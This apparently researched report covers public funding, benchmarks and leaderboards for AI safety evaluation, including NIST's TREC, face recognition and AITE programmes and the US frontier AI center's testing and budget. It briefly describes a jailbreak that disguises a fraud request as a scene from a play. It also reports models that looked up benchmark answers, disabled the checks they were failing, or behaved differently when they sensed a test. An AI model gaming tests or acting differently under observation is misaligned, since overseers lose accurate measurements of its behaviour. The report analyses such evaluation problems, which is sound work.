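# Public Funding and Public Leaderboards for AI Safety Evaluation

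## What AI safety evaluations are, who pays for them, and who publishes rankings

An AI safety evaluation is a planned test that helps people judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could cause serious harm or help someone who means to. It may examine what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The harms range from online fraud to help with a biological weapon.

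The companies that develop AI models test them before release. Since 2023 governments have also paid for tests, and a growing number of universities, non-profits and firms publish rankings based on test results. Testing methods are still unsettled. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

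### From a test item to a published rank

Suppose a health ministry fears that criminals will use chatbots to attack hospitals. It pays a contractor to write 100 requests for help with such an attack. One of them asks for an email that would trick a payroll clerk into giving up a password. The contractor wrote this request as a scene from a play, because a model that refuses a plain request will sometimes agree to a disguised one. The request is a test item, and it comes with a rubric, or marking scheme. A response scores zero if it is a refusal or only makes general remarks about fraud, and one point if it provides an email that a criminal could send unchanged.

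A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the contractor gives model A the item five times, and each attempt is called a trial. A second language model marks the answers against the rubric, and people check a sample of its marks. Model A writes a usable email in two of the five trials. Across all 100 items, model A gives usable help in 12% of trials, model B in 9%, and model C in 15%.

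The whole exercise is an evaluation. It is also a benchmark, because the tasks and scoring are fixed and anyone with the items can run the same test on a fourth model. If the ministry publishes a table with B first, A second and C third, and updates it as new models come out, the table is a leaderboard. A scorecard grades companies on their practices and disclosures as well as their models. A non-profit might give B's developer a low grade for publishing none of its own test results, even though B tops the ministry's table.

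The order of the models in that table is uncertain. For model A, the standard error from the choice of items could be as large as √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3 percentage points. That gives a margin of about 6 points either way, which is larger than the 3-point gaps between the models. Testing all three on the same items makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a careful publisher would still hesitate to call B safer than A. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

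### Capabilities, safeguards and behaviour without an attacker

The ministry's benchmark tests how strong a model's safeguards are. A safeguard is anything in or around a model that stops it from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The trick with the play is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block.

A test of dangerous capabilities measures whether a model could do something harmful if nothing held it back, such as finding a weak point in a hospital's network and writing the code to get in. A refusal hides this ability, so testers adjust the wording, the tools and the computing time until the model performs at the level they want to measure. This is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that without effective elicitation, an evaluator may badly misjudge what a model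 can do. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The most direct capability tests are uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than with, for example, an internet search alone.

The remaining kind of test, which evaluators call a propensity test, involves no attacker. For example, a hospital asks the model to repair its booking system, and the tester watches whether the model, unprompted, breaks into a server it isn't authorized to access. The special difficulty is that models sometimes behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. The network's guide advises evaluators to report any remarks showing that the model is aware of this, and adds that a model may be aware without remarking on it.

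A good result on one kind of test does not substitute for results on the others. A weak model with no safeguards may be harmless, and a very capable one may be safe only as long as its safeguards hold. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is far better than the older GPT-2 by any ordinary measure of performance but may count as less safe because it could produce a weapon design that GPT-2 could not. Readers therefore need to know which property a ranking measures before they can tell whether a high rank means a safer model.

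### How a score can mislead

Suppose the ministry posts its 100 items online, and model A's developer includes them in the web data used to train the next version. The new model refuses all 100 but may be no better at refusing requests outside the test. The presence of test items in a model's training data is called contamination, and it inflates the score. The usual defence is held-out data, which are items the tester keeps from developers. NIST calls such data "sequestered" or "blind".

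Gaming means raising a score without improving the property it is meant to measure. For example, Model C's developer could make it refuse every message that contains the word "hospital". C would rise in the rankings, but nurses would find it useless, and criminals would get around the refusal by writing "clinic" instead. Models can also find shortcuts themselves. The international network lists cases in which models looked up benchmark answers online or disabled the checks they were failing.

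Even an honest score on secret items may measure the wrong thing. Safety benchmarks are most open to criticism on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, the ministry may learn little about the danger to hospitals from the share of usable scam emails, because criminals may already write good emails and be held back by something else. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which counts a trivial lapse the same as a catastrophic one. They point out that halving such a rate may not halve the harm.

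A model can become less reliable while its benchmark scores change little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, cites a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

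### Why the market pays for too little testing

Good tests are expensive, and whoever pays for one gets only a small part of the benefit. Once a sound result is public, every buyer, regulator and journalist can use it for free, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Economists call this a public good and expect private firms to supply too little of it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the argument into a small model. Society as a whole should go on improving a benchmark until the next improvement costs as much as it is worth to everyone. A private producer receives only a fraction of that worth, which they call α, and so stops at the point where

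cost of the next improvement = α × its value to everyone.

If α is one tenth, the producer turns down any improvement that costs more than a tenth of what it is worth. The producer also has to keep paying to update the benchmark. A test item separates good models from better ones only while its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, so each generation of models makes some items obsolete, and replacing them requires scarcer experts. Esposito and Zhang cite pay data from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation work. These professionals earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more.

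The reasoning is sound given its assumptions, but α is one of them, and the paper does not measure the size of the shortfall. Held-out data also complicates the argument, because someone who keeps test items secret can charge for each run, which makes a private testing business possible. However, its most obvious customer is the model's developer, which creates a conflict of interest.

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies evaluators by their distance from the developer. First-party evaluators are the developers themselves, second-party evaluators are their contractors, and third-party evaluators are independent. A developer that tests itself has a stake in the result and can influence it without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run and which scores to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025)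 compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They studied topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, but not dangerous capabilities. They found that developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial and in some areas declining, while third parties covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. Developers told them in interviews that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or comply with a rule.

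Buyers cannot easily correct for this, because developers know things that buyers do not, such as what went into the training data, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal tests. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Partial disclosure helped them considerably in avoiding bad systems. Even with full disclosure, they used AI less than they should have.

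Some of the harm also falls on people who are not the chatbot company's customers, such as the hospital's patients in the example. Even a perfectly informed buyer might not pay extra for safeguards that protect them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this among the market failures that weaken companies' incentives to reduce risk.

All this makes a case for outside money, but money alone does not guarantee independence. Third-party evaluators also need access to the models and, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes, permission from developers to test them for risks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network. Groups that designed tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most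 partly independent. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but the records show no Kenyan runs of the models. The sample is small and the evidence comes from documents, but it suggests that paying only for test items is not enough to secure a fully independent evaluation.

### How public money reaches evaluations

Governments can pay for AI safety evaluations in several ways, which differ in who decides what to test and who bears the loss if the test turns out badly.

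- In-house staff: the government hires its own testers, chooses the targets itself and keeps the expertise.
- Grants: an agency pays a university or non-profit, usually in advance, for work that the researchers have largely designed. Adan and colleagues treat grant money as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, unlike free computing credits, which a company can withdraw.
- Bounties: the agency announces a price for each result it accepts, such as a working test task or a new jailbreak. Failed attempts cost it little beyond the time to review them.
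- Tenders: the agency writes a specification, bidders compete, and the winner delivers under contract. The agency has to know in some detail what it wants before it starts.
- Hosted test facilities: the agency builds a test, guards the data and invites developers to submit their models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which opened in July 2026, is of this kind.

Besides NIST itself, two public bodies matter most here. The first is a center within NIST that tests frontier AI (the most capable models). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its work covers "demonstrable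 risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It is also meant to help secure American dominance of international standards, so a public tester may be independent of developers and still have interests of its own. The second is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the new name put the emphasis on national security and crime.

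Governments publish some rankings. For example, NIST has ranked face recognition software by accuracy since 2017, according to Brookings. But the best-known scorecards of AI companies come from outside government, from sources such as the non-profit Future of Life Institute and academic researchers. Private organisations also run leaderboards of model safeguards.

Anyone who spends public money on AI safety evaluations faces three questions: how to choose which evaluations to fund, whether a few expensive evaluations are a better use of the money than many cheap ones, and whether published safety rankings lead developers to make safer models or only to get better scores.

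A published ranking is only as good as the tests that someone paid for. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. That alone does not prove any of them wrong, since two designers may define "bias" in different but equally defensible ways. The BBQ benchmark is harder to defend because its accuracy score is supposed to reflect bias, yet it ranked the models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. That score is often the only bias figure developers report for new commercial models. A developer under pressure to improve its BBQ ranking could therefore do so by building a model that reasons better but is just as biased.

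## NIST's public tests: text search, face recognition and the 2026 blind testbed

The US government has long paid for public comparisons of software. NIST sets a task, supplies the data and the scoring, and compares the participants' systems. It has done this for text search since 1992 and for face recognition since 1999, and in July 2026 it opened a similar test for general AI models. None of these programmes measures how dangerous an AI model is, but the older two have long records, and economists have tried to work out whether one of them was worth the money.

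### Text search and the return on public money

In 1990, researchers had trouble proving that one way of searching documents was better than another, because the largest test collection in common use held about 12,000 documents and research groups scored their systems in different ways. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked Donna Harman of NIST to build a much larger collection for one of its programmes. Harman convinced the agency to share it, and NIST set up a competition around it, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in 1992 with about 750,000 documents.

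A TREC test collection consists of documents, queries, and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Participants run their systems on the documents, NIST compares the results, and everyone meets at a workshop to discuss what worked and what failed. Outsiders can get the queries and judgments too, some months later. Over the years, NIST added separate competitions, called tracks, for tasks such as video search, spam filtering and finding legal documents.

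In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to estimate what TREC had been worth. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, compared what happened with what would have happened without TREC. Economists usually make such comparisons by asking users how much time and material a programme saved them. This method failed for TREC because many researchers could not say what they would have done without it. Some would have chosen different research, and some companies might never have existed. The search engine Inktomi, for example, grew out of a formula that a Berkeley researcher had published at TREC.

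The team turned to contingent valuation, a survey technique that environmental economists use to put a price on things like clean air. The survey asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to their organisation's research. After a yes the sum went up, and after a no it went down. The formula for the sum was

sum = (M + N × R × V × P) × X.

M is the fee to join an organisation that supplies language data, about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. N is the number of people at the respondent's organisation who work on search, R is the share of them the respondent could speak for, and V is the yearly cost of one of these people, about $146,000. P is a percentage that started at 50%, and X is the number of years the respondent's organisation had used TREC.

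At a company with ten search researchers and ten years of use, a respondent who could speak for all ten researchers would first be asked whether TREC had been worth at least $9.3 million. The figure would rise to $12.2 million (P = 70%) after a yes and fall to $5.7 million (P = 25%) after a no.

The estimate is based on the 93 respondents, out of 404, who worked for American organisations. From their answers, the team valued TREC at $105 million for the years up to 2009. They then scaled this up in proportion to research spending to include organisations that had not answered, and got $153 million. Running TREC had cost about $29 million, and attendees' travel and fees came to another $1 million. With costs and benefits discounted at 7% a year, the benefits were 3.35 times the costs before scaling up and 5.07 times afterwards.

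These ratios are less exact than they look. The team recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional group for search researchers, and it acknowledges that people who had benefited were more likely to answer. Answers in this kind of bidding game also tend to depend on the opening figure, which here included half the cost of the organisation's search staff. The wording of the question probably raised the answers too, because it first listed ways research might have suffered without TREC and then asked respondents to imagine justifying their use of it to an accountant.

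Much of the total also comes from a few large answers. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million. Among respondents who gave a figure, the 13 from American search and software companies averaged $6.5 million, compared with $0.4 million for those from universities. One of the 13 answered $27.6 million, and without that answer the lower ratio would fall from 3.35 to roughly 2.5. The text gives the cost of running TREC as $41.7 million, but the items listed add up to $29 million, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

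But the ratios leave out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents estimated that better search engines had cut web search time by more than half between 1999 and 2009, and they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. By those estimates, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues thought the estimates were too subjective to convert into dollars. TREC probably repaid its cost, since it would have lost money only if respondents had overstated its value more than threefold and people who search the web had gained almost nothing.

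The survey is also useful to funders because it shows that the tracks differed greatly in value. Of the respondents who used the original search track, 77% called it very important to their research, compared with only 16% of those who used the spam track. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said that TREC had revitalised research on search but mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those that search companies were using.

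Much of TREC's value came from data that people could use on their own. All but two of the 93 respondents had used the test collections, and 85% of those users called them very important, compared with 55% for the workshops. TREC's openness helped people who never attended, but an open collection has no protection against contamination.

### Face recognition on photographs that vendors never see

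TREC sends data to its participants, whereas developers in NIST's face recognition tests send their software to NIST. Each developer packages its program so that NIST can run it without seeing how it works, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developer never sees. This protects the test from contamination and the developer's trade secrets from rivals. Protecting trade secrets matters for turnout, since Rowe and colleagues suspected that some companies had stayed away from TREC workshops for fear of revealing their techniques. NIST charges no fee, but developers must do the engineering work of fitting their programs to its interface. NIST then publishes each program's results under the developer's name.

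NIST called the tests the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until July 2023, when it split them into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and a second programme for other kinds of face analysis, such as estimating a person's age.

The best-known results are in Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), which reports on 127 programs from most of the industry. The main database held 26.6 million photographs, largely police mugshots, of 12.3 million people. Few private organisations could have assembled it. In the search test, a program receives a photograph and must find another of the same person among millions.

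To measure progress, the team exactly repeated a test of programs submitted in October 2013, whose results NIST had published in 2014. The database held 1.6 million people.

| How often the best program missed the right person | 2013 | 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% | about 18 times |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | about 19 times |
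| Right person below the cut-off, with false alarms in at most 1 in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% | about 6 times |

NIST (2018) announced that face recognition software had become 20 times better. That figure is a fair summary for a detective who has one photograph and time to look through a list of candidates. A licensing office that checks thousands of applicants a day for false identities can't review a list for each one, so it sets a cut-off score that keeps false alarms rare. With such a cut-off, the improvement was about sixfold, and even the best program missed more than 10% of the people it should have found in a database of 12 million.

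The programs' ranking also depended on the measure. One from Microsoft most often put the right person first, but programs from two other developers, Yitu and SIAT, missed fewer people when false alarms had to be rare. Error rates in a given scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, so a buyer who knew only that face recognition had improved twentyfold could still have bought a bad product.

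### The gap between demographic groups

A low average error rate can hide high rates for some groups of people. NIST studied this separately in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 programs, most of them commercial, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from American police, visa, immigration and border records.

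The study distinguished two kinds of error. In a false negative, the program fails to match two photographs of the same person. At a passport gate, this usually means the traveller has to try again. In a false positive, the program matches photographs of two different people, which can let an impostor through or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several programs developed in China, however, had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training images matters. False positive rates were also higher for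 women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. But Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives for some highly accurate search programs, so large gaps were not inevitable.

After 2019 NIST turned this one-off study into an ongoing comparison. The *FRTE Demographics* page, whose table was last updated in March 2025, covers programs that compare two photographs. NIST sets each program's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It measures the false match rate in 50 groups, defined by region of birth, age and sex, and lists the highest and lowest rates and their ratio. NIST also shows differences by sex and region on its leaderboard for search programs.

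In September 2022, the French company Idemia announced that its program had the most equal results among the 100 most accurate in the test, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. The company chose which result to advertise, but the announcement shows that at least one vendor saw commercial value in a good score on the new measure.

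Large gaps remain, however. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), presented at a conference in June 2026, gives results for one program on men aged 20 to 35. The program's false match rate ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. The worst rate is about 15 times the best and about 20 times what the threshold is nominally set to allow. The hundredfold gap from 2019 covers different programs and a wider range of people, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the gap has shrunk.

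In May 2026 Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that, in the sister programme, differences between groups were falling among the newest age-estimation software. But judging someone's age is a different task from recognising them. There is stronger evidence that overall accuracy is still improving. Grother described the gains as broad and durable, and said the remaining errors came mostly from very poor photographs, long-term ageing, children and injuries. In August 2026 ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* gave the company's own figure of over 40% fewer errors in identifying visa photographs than with its 2025 entry.

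### Did the ranking or deep learning bring the errors down?

NIST attributes most of the improvement to developers replacing their older methods with convolutional neural networks between 2013 and 2018. These networks learn from large numbers of labelled images which features distinguish one face from another. Grother and colleagues called the change a revolution. NIST said in its 2019 update that this explanation came from discussions with the developers, and that the best programs had improved substantially again during 2018.

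The timing supports them. NIST was already testing face recognition between 2010 and 2013, when the leading vendor, NEC, cut its misses by only about 30% and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. If misses had kept falling at NEC's pace, the best program in 2018 would still have put the wrong person first in more than 2% of searches, about ten times the actual rate. So even if the tests caused all of the earlier improvement, which is unlikely, that trend explains only a small part of the later improvement.

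The ranking could still have helped neural networks spread. By 2018 at least 28 developers had programs that beat the best one from 2013. A vendor near the bottom of a public table has a strong reason to find out what the leaders are doing, and its customers have a reason to leave. NIST also used the results to urge users to update their software. But neural networks might have spread just as fast without NIST, since researchers were publishing the methods openly and comparing them on other benchmarks, such as Labeled Faces in the Wild. Grother and colleagues considered that benchmark too easy to show how a program would do in a large government database. Even so, benchmarks like it may have helped the technology spread, rather than NIST's ranking.

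NIST has stated that its evaluations "fostered improvements in the state of the art", but its reports contain no comparison that could establish this. They would need to compare the tested companies with similar ones that stayed out, or the tested technology with a similar one that had no public ranking. Researchers could also use NIST's record of submission dates to check whether vendors narrowed the gaps between demographic groups faster once NIST began to publish them. Better training data and newer networks could also explain faster narrowing, but this would be less likely if the gaps shrank faster than overall errors did.

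The causal case is stronger for TREC than for the face recognition tests, which mainly showed vendors and buyers how well products worked. Nobody had a large shared text collection until TREC provided one in 1992, and many company researchers said they could not have done their work without such a collection.

Face recognition is also unusually easy to score, because government records usually show whether two photographs are of the same person. No such record shows whether a chatbot's answer would bring an amateur closer to building a weapon. NIST's success with faces is therefore good evidence that a public body can keep data secret and run a fair comparison for years, but weak evidence that it can measure how dangerous an AI model is.

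### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST generally doesn't choose which systems to test, and tests only technology that the owner has submitted. NIST (2024) said this in a document about ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI, starting with language models. ARIA was designed to combine tests of the model, attempts to break its safeguards, and trials with users. Participants could ask NIST to keep their names out of the published results.

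The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is closer to the face recognition tests. It too takes volunteers, but it publishes their names. NIST (2026) set out the plan in a short road map. Volunteers can take part in two ways. A data provider, such as a laboratory with unpublished measurements, contributes a dataset that nobody else has access to and a task to perform on it. In return, it learns how well leading models perform that task, without having to run the test itself. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. NIST handles the data and the models under the rules for controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material.

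AITE began with three tasks that all involve reading images. NIST's *AITE Overview* explains their purpose, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives the first scores.

| Task | What the model has to do | Trials | First score, with 95% interval (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Judge whether a diagram shows no quantum dot, one or two, and give a probability for each | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
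| Genomics | Judge from an image and a text whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Judge whether three frames from a video show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons, and engineers trying to build quantum computers from them spend a lot of time tuning them by hand. A model that reads the diagrams reliably could take over part of that work. A model that does the genomics task well would save experts from checking variants one at a time, and one that does the public safety task well could help emergency services monitor more cameras than people can watch.

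All three scores belong to a single system, which NIST calls "Example Model 1" and describes only as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. The evaluation period began in August 2026, and this was still the only entry in the middle of that month. The scores are more informative about the tests than about AI. In genomics, the model's error rate was higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the test leaves plenty of room for better models to stand out. NIST deserves credit for publishing the intervals. The one for public safety is so wide that a second model would need a very different score to be clearly better or worse.

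NIST's documents describe AITE as measuring the state of the art, and its first tasks test how well a model performs, not what harm it could do. Even the public safety task only tests whether a model can spot an emergency. The documents therefore don't support Defense One's (2026) description of AITE as focused on "AI model safety analysis". A top score in genomics would indicate skill in biology, which could make a model more dangerous in the wrong hands.

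NIST eventually wants the programme to have tests "on the order of hundreds of tasks/datasets/domains", running automatically, and plans to get there in four phases. In the first, it accepts a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out its procedures. In the second, it accepts a few more and tries to widen the range of subjects and methods. In the third, it aims to increase the numbers rapidly, and in the fourth, to keep increasing them and keep up with "emerging needs". The road map gives no dates, because the pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

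NIST tests models in the order they arrive, but in the early phases it will select data providers by the expected ease and impact of adding their tests to AITE. It does not say how it will weigh ease against impact, what counts as impact, or who decides.

Suppose a hospital offers 5,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses, and a biosecurity laboratory offers a test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. A computer can score answers against the diagnoses in minutes. The virus test needs specialists to write and mark it, strict security, and perhaps months of argument about what counts as help. Unless NIST gives impact far more weight than ease, it will choose the scans. That is a sensible way to try out a new system, but if NIST chooses the same way in later phases, AITE could end up with hundreds of tests and very few of the ones that matter most for safety.

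A large collection of tasks would still be useful for some purposes. NIST warns against expecting results on the current handful of tasks to carry over to new ones, but hopes that some generalisation will be possible with many. That will work only if the tasks are a reasonable sample of what people want to know. A hundred image-reading tasks, for example, would be little help in judging whether a model deceives its users.

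One advantage of AITE for testing dangerous capabilities is that it can use data its owners don't want to publish, such as questions about weapons. But it relies on companies to enter voluntarily. Most of the face recognition industry entered NIST's tests, where a good result helps to sell the product. A company that expects its model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities has little to gain by entering, and the public would learn nothing from its absence. NIST does intend to include open-source models, which anyone can download, but the most capable models are not open-source.

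TREC's return of three to five dollars on each dollar is also a poor guide to AITE's return. Most TREC users valued the collections above all, and they could experiment with them on their own for years. AITE has to keep its data private to prevent contamination, so outsiders get only the scores. Its benefits will depend on whether data providers bring important problems and whether the scores change what developers build or buyers choose.

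## The US center for frontier AI: what it chooses to test and what it publishes

The AI Technology Evaluation depends on volunteers and so far measures only performance. NIST's center for frontier AI, now called CAISI, also tests for danger. It can test any publicly downloadable model without permission, and agreements with several American companies give it access to unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The center has published only a small share of them.

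### A mandate centred on national security

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, into CAISI and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. When CAISI later became CAISSI, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in the center's official description.

According to NIST, the center leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. NIST gives examples of the "demonstrable risks" the center focuses on (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons) but doesn't define the term. In practice, this focus favours dangers that a tester can show in a laboratory. Showing that a model can write a working attack on a web browser is easier than showing that it would deceive its operators in some future situation, and the center's 2026 assessments contain many hacking tests and no tests of deception.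 In these assessments, the center publishes scores for hacking ability. On dangerous biology, it reports only how often and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, without checking whether the answers are right, and it reports nothing on chemical weapons. The center tests models in all three fields, so secrecy probably explains part of the gap in what it publishes.

The mandate also treats American and adversary AI systems differently. It covers the capabilities of both, but mentions backdoors, security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence only in connection with adversaries' systems. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave the center seventeen tasks by CAISI's count, reinforced this difference. According to a March 2026 NIST presentation, the plan calls for published evaluations of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.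 NIST's summary lists no matching instruction to publish evaluations of American models.

The center can supplement its own tests with outside expertise and benchmarks. It chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which can draw on specialists from bodies such as the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Research agreements with outside groups, including the evaluator METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, give it access to private benchmarks. Borrowing a good private benchmark costs a small public tester much less than writing one. But NIST's account of the center's work includes no rule for deciding which possible test to fund next.

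### About $15 million a year

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The center also has a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), which pays for federal agencies' technology projects. TMF's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* dates the award to July 2024 and puts the amount committed so far at $6.2 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger center, spreads the award over two years and estimates the center's budget at about $15 million. The $55 million that some trade reports attribute to the center is for all of NIST's AI work.

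IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its AI readiness tasks under the Action Plan. A minimal version would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027. To get these figures, IFP listed the center's tasks, estimated the staff each would need after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at UK AISI, and allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee.

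| Work | Yearly cost in the $84 million estimate |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Management, support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | about $32 million |

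IFP budgets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $7 million for outside experts. It budgets computing at 8%, or just under $6 million. Under this plan, the government laboratory would do most of its own work and have little left to fund evaluations elsewhere.

The estimate assumes that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which the center's own record makes doubtful. In late 2025 CAISI measured the hacking skills of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, with two benchmarks called CVE-Bench and Cybench. When CAISI (2026) tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the following April, it reported scores on neither benchmark and used a harder set of hacking puzzles. If tests become outdated within months, $24.6 million a year for developing them may be too low. But part of the $84 million would pay for standards diplomacy and for tracking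 foreign competitors, so a funder interested only in safety tests could spend less.

### How the center judges a test

The center also writes voluntary guidance on testing. Its draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and divides the work into three stages. Evaluators first decide what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that fit. They then design the test, run it and look for bugs. Finally, they analyse the results, share the details and limit their claims to what the evidence supports.

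In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and covers reliability too little. Average accuracy doesn't show whether an AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks always fails on the same 30%, which its owner could then keep away from it, or fails unpredictably on different tasks each time. Drawing on tests of 14 leading models, with five runs of each task, the researchers found that reliability had improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also wanted evaluators to report how severe the failures were.

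Their point is strong for people who want to rely on an AI agent. For misuse, however, unreliability is less reassuring, because an attacker can try again. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts by Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, to break into a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack once. If its true success rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, someone who made ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders. Even so, the full record of attempts is much more useful here than the average, and the two institutes deserve credit for publishing the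 single success.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST summarises its argument as being that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. The center's assessments show what such a model can do. It treats AI models as students and test items as exam questions, an approach that psychologists call item response theory. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each item j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the item is

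p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

The center estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, giving each subject area equal weight. It then converts the abilities into scores, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In the DeepSeek V4 assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

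This makes it possible to compare models that took somewhat different tests, but it reduces ability to a single number. Under the formula, a model with a higher score is more likely to solve any given item. In practice, DeepSeek V4 scored 199 points below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but did slightly better on all three mathematics benchmarks and much worse on a programming benchmark. For a reader who cares about one subject, the scores for that subject are more useful.

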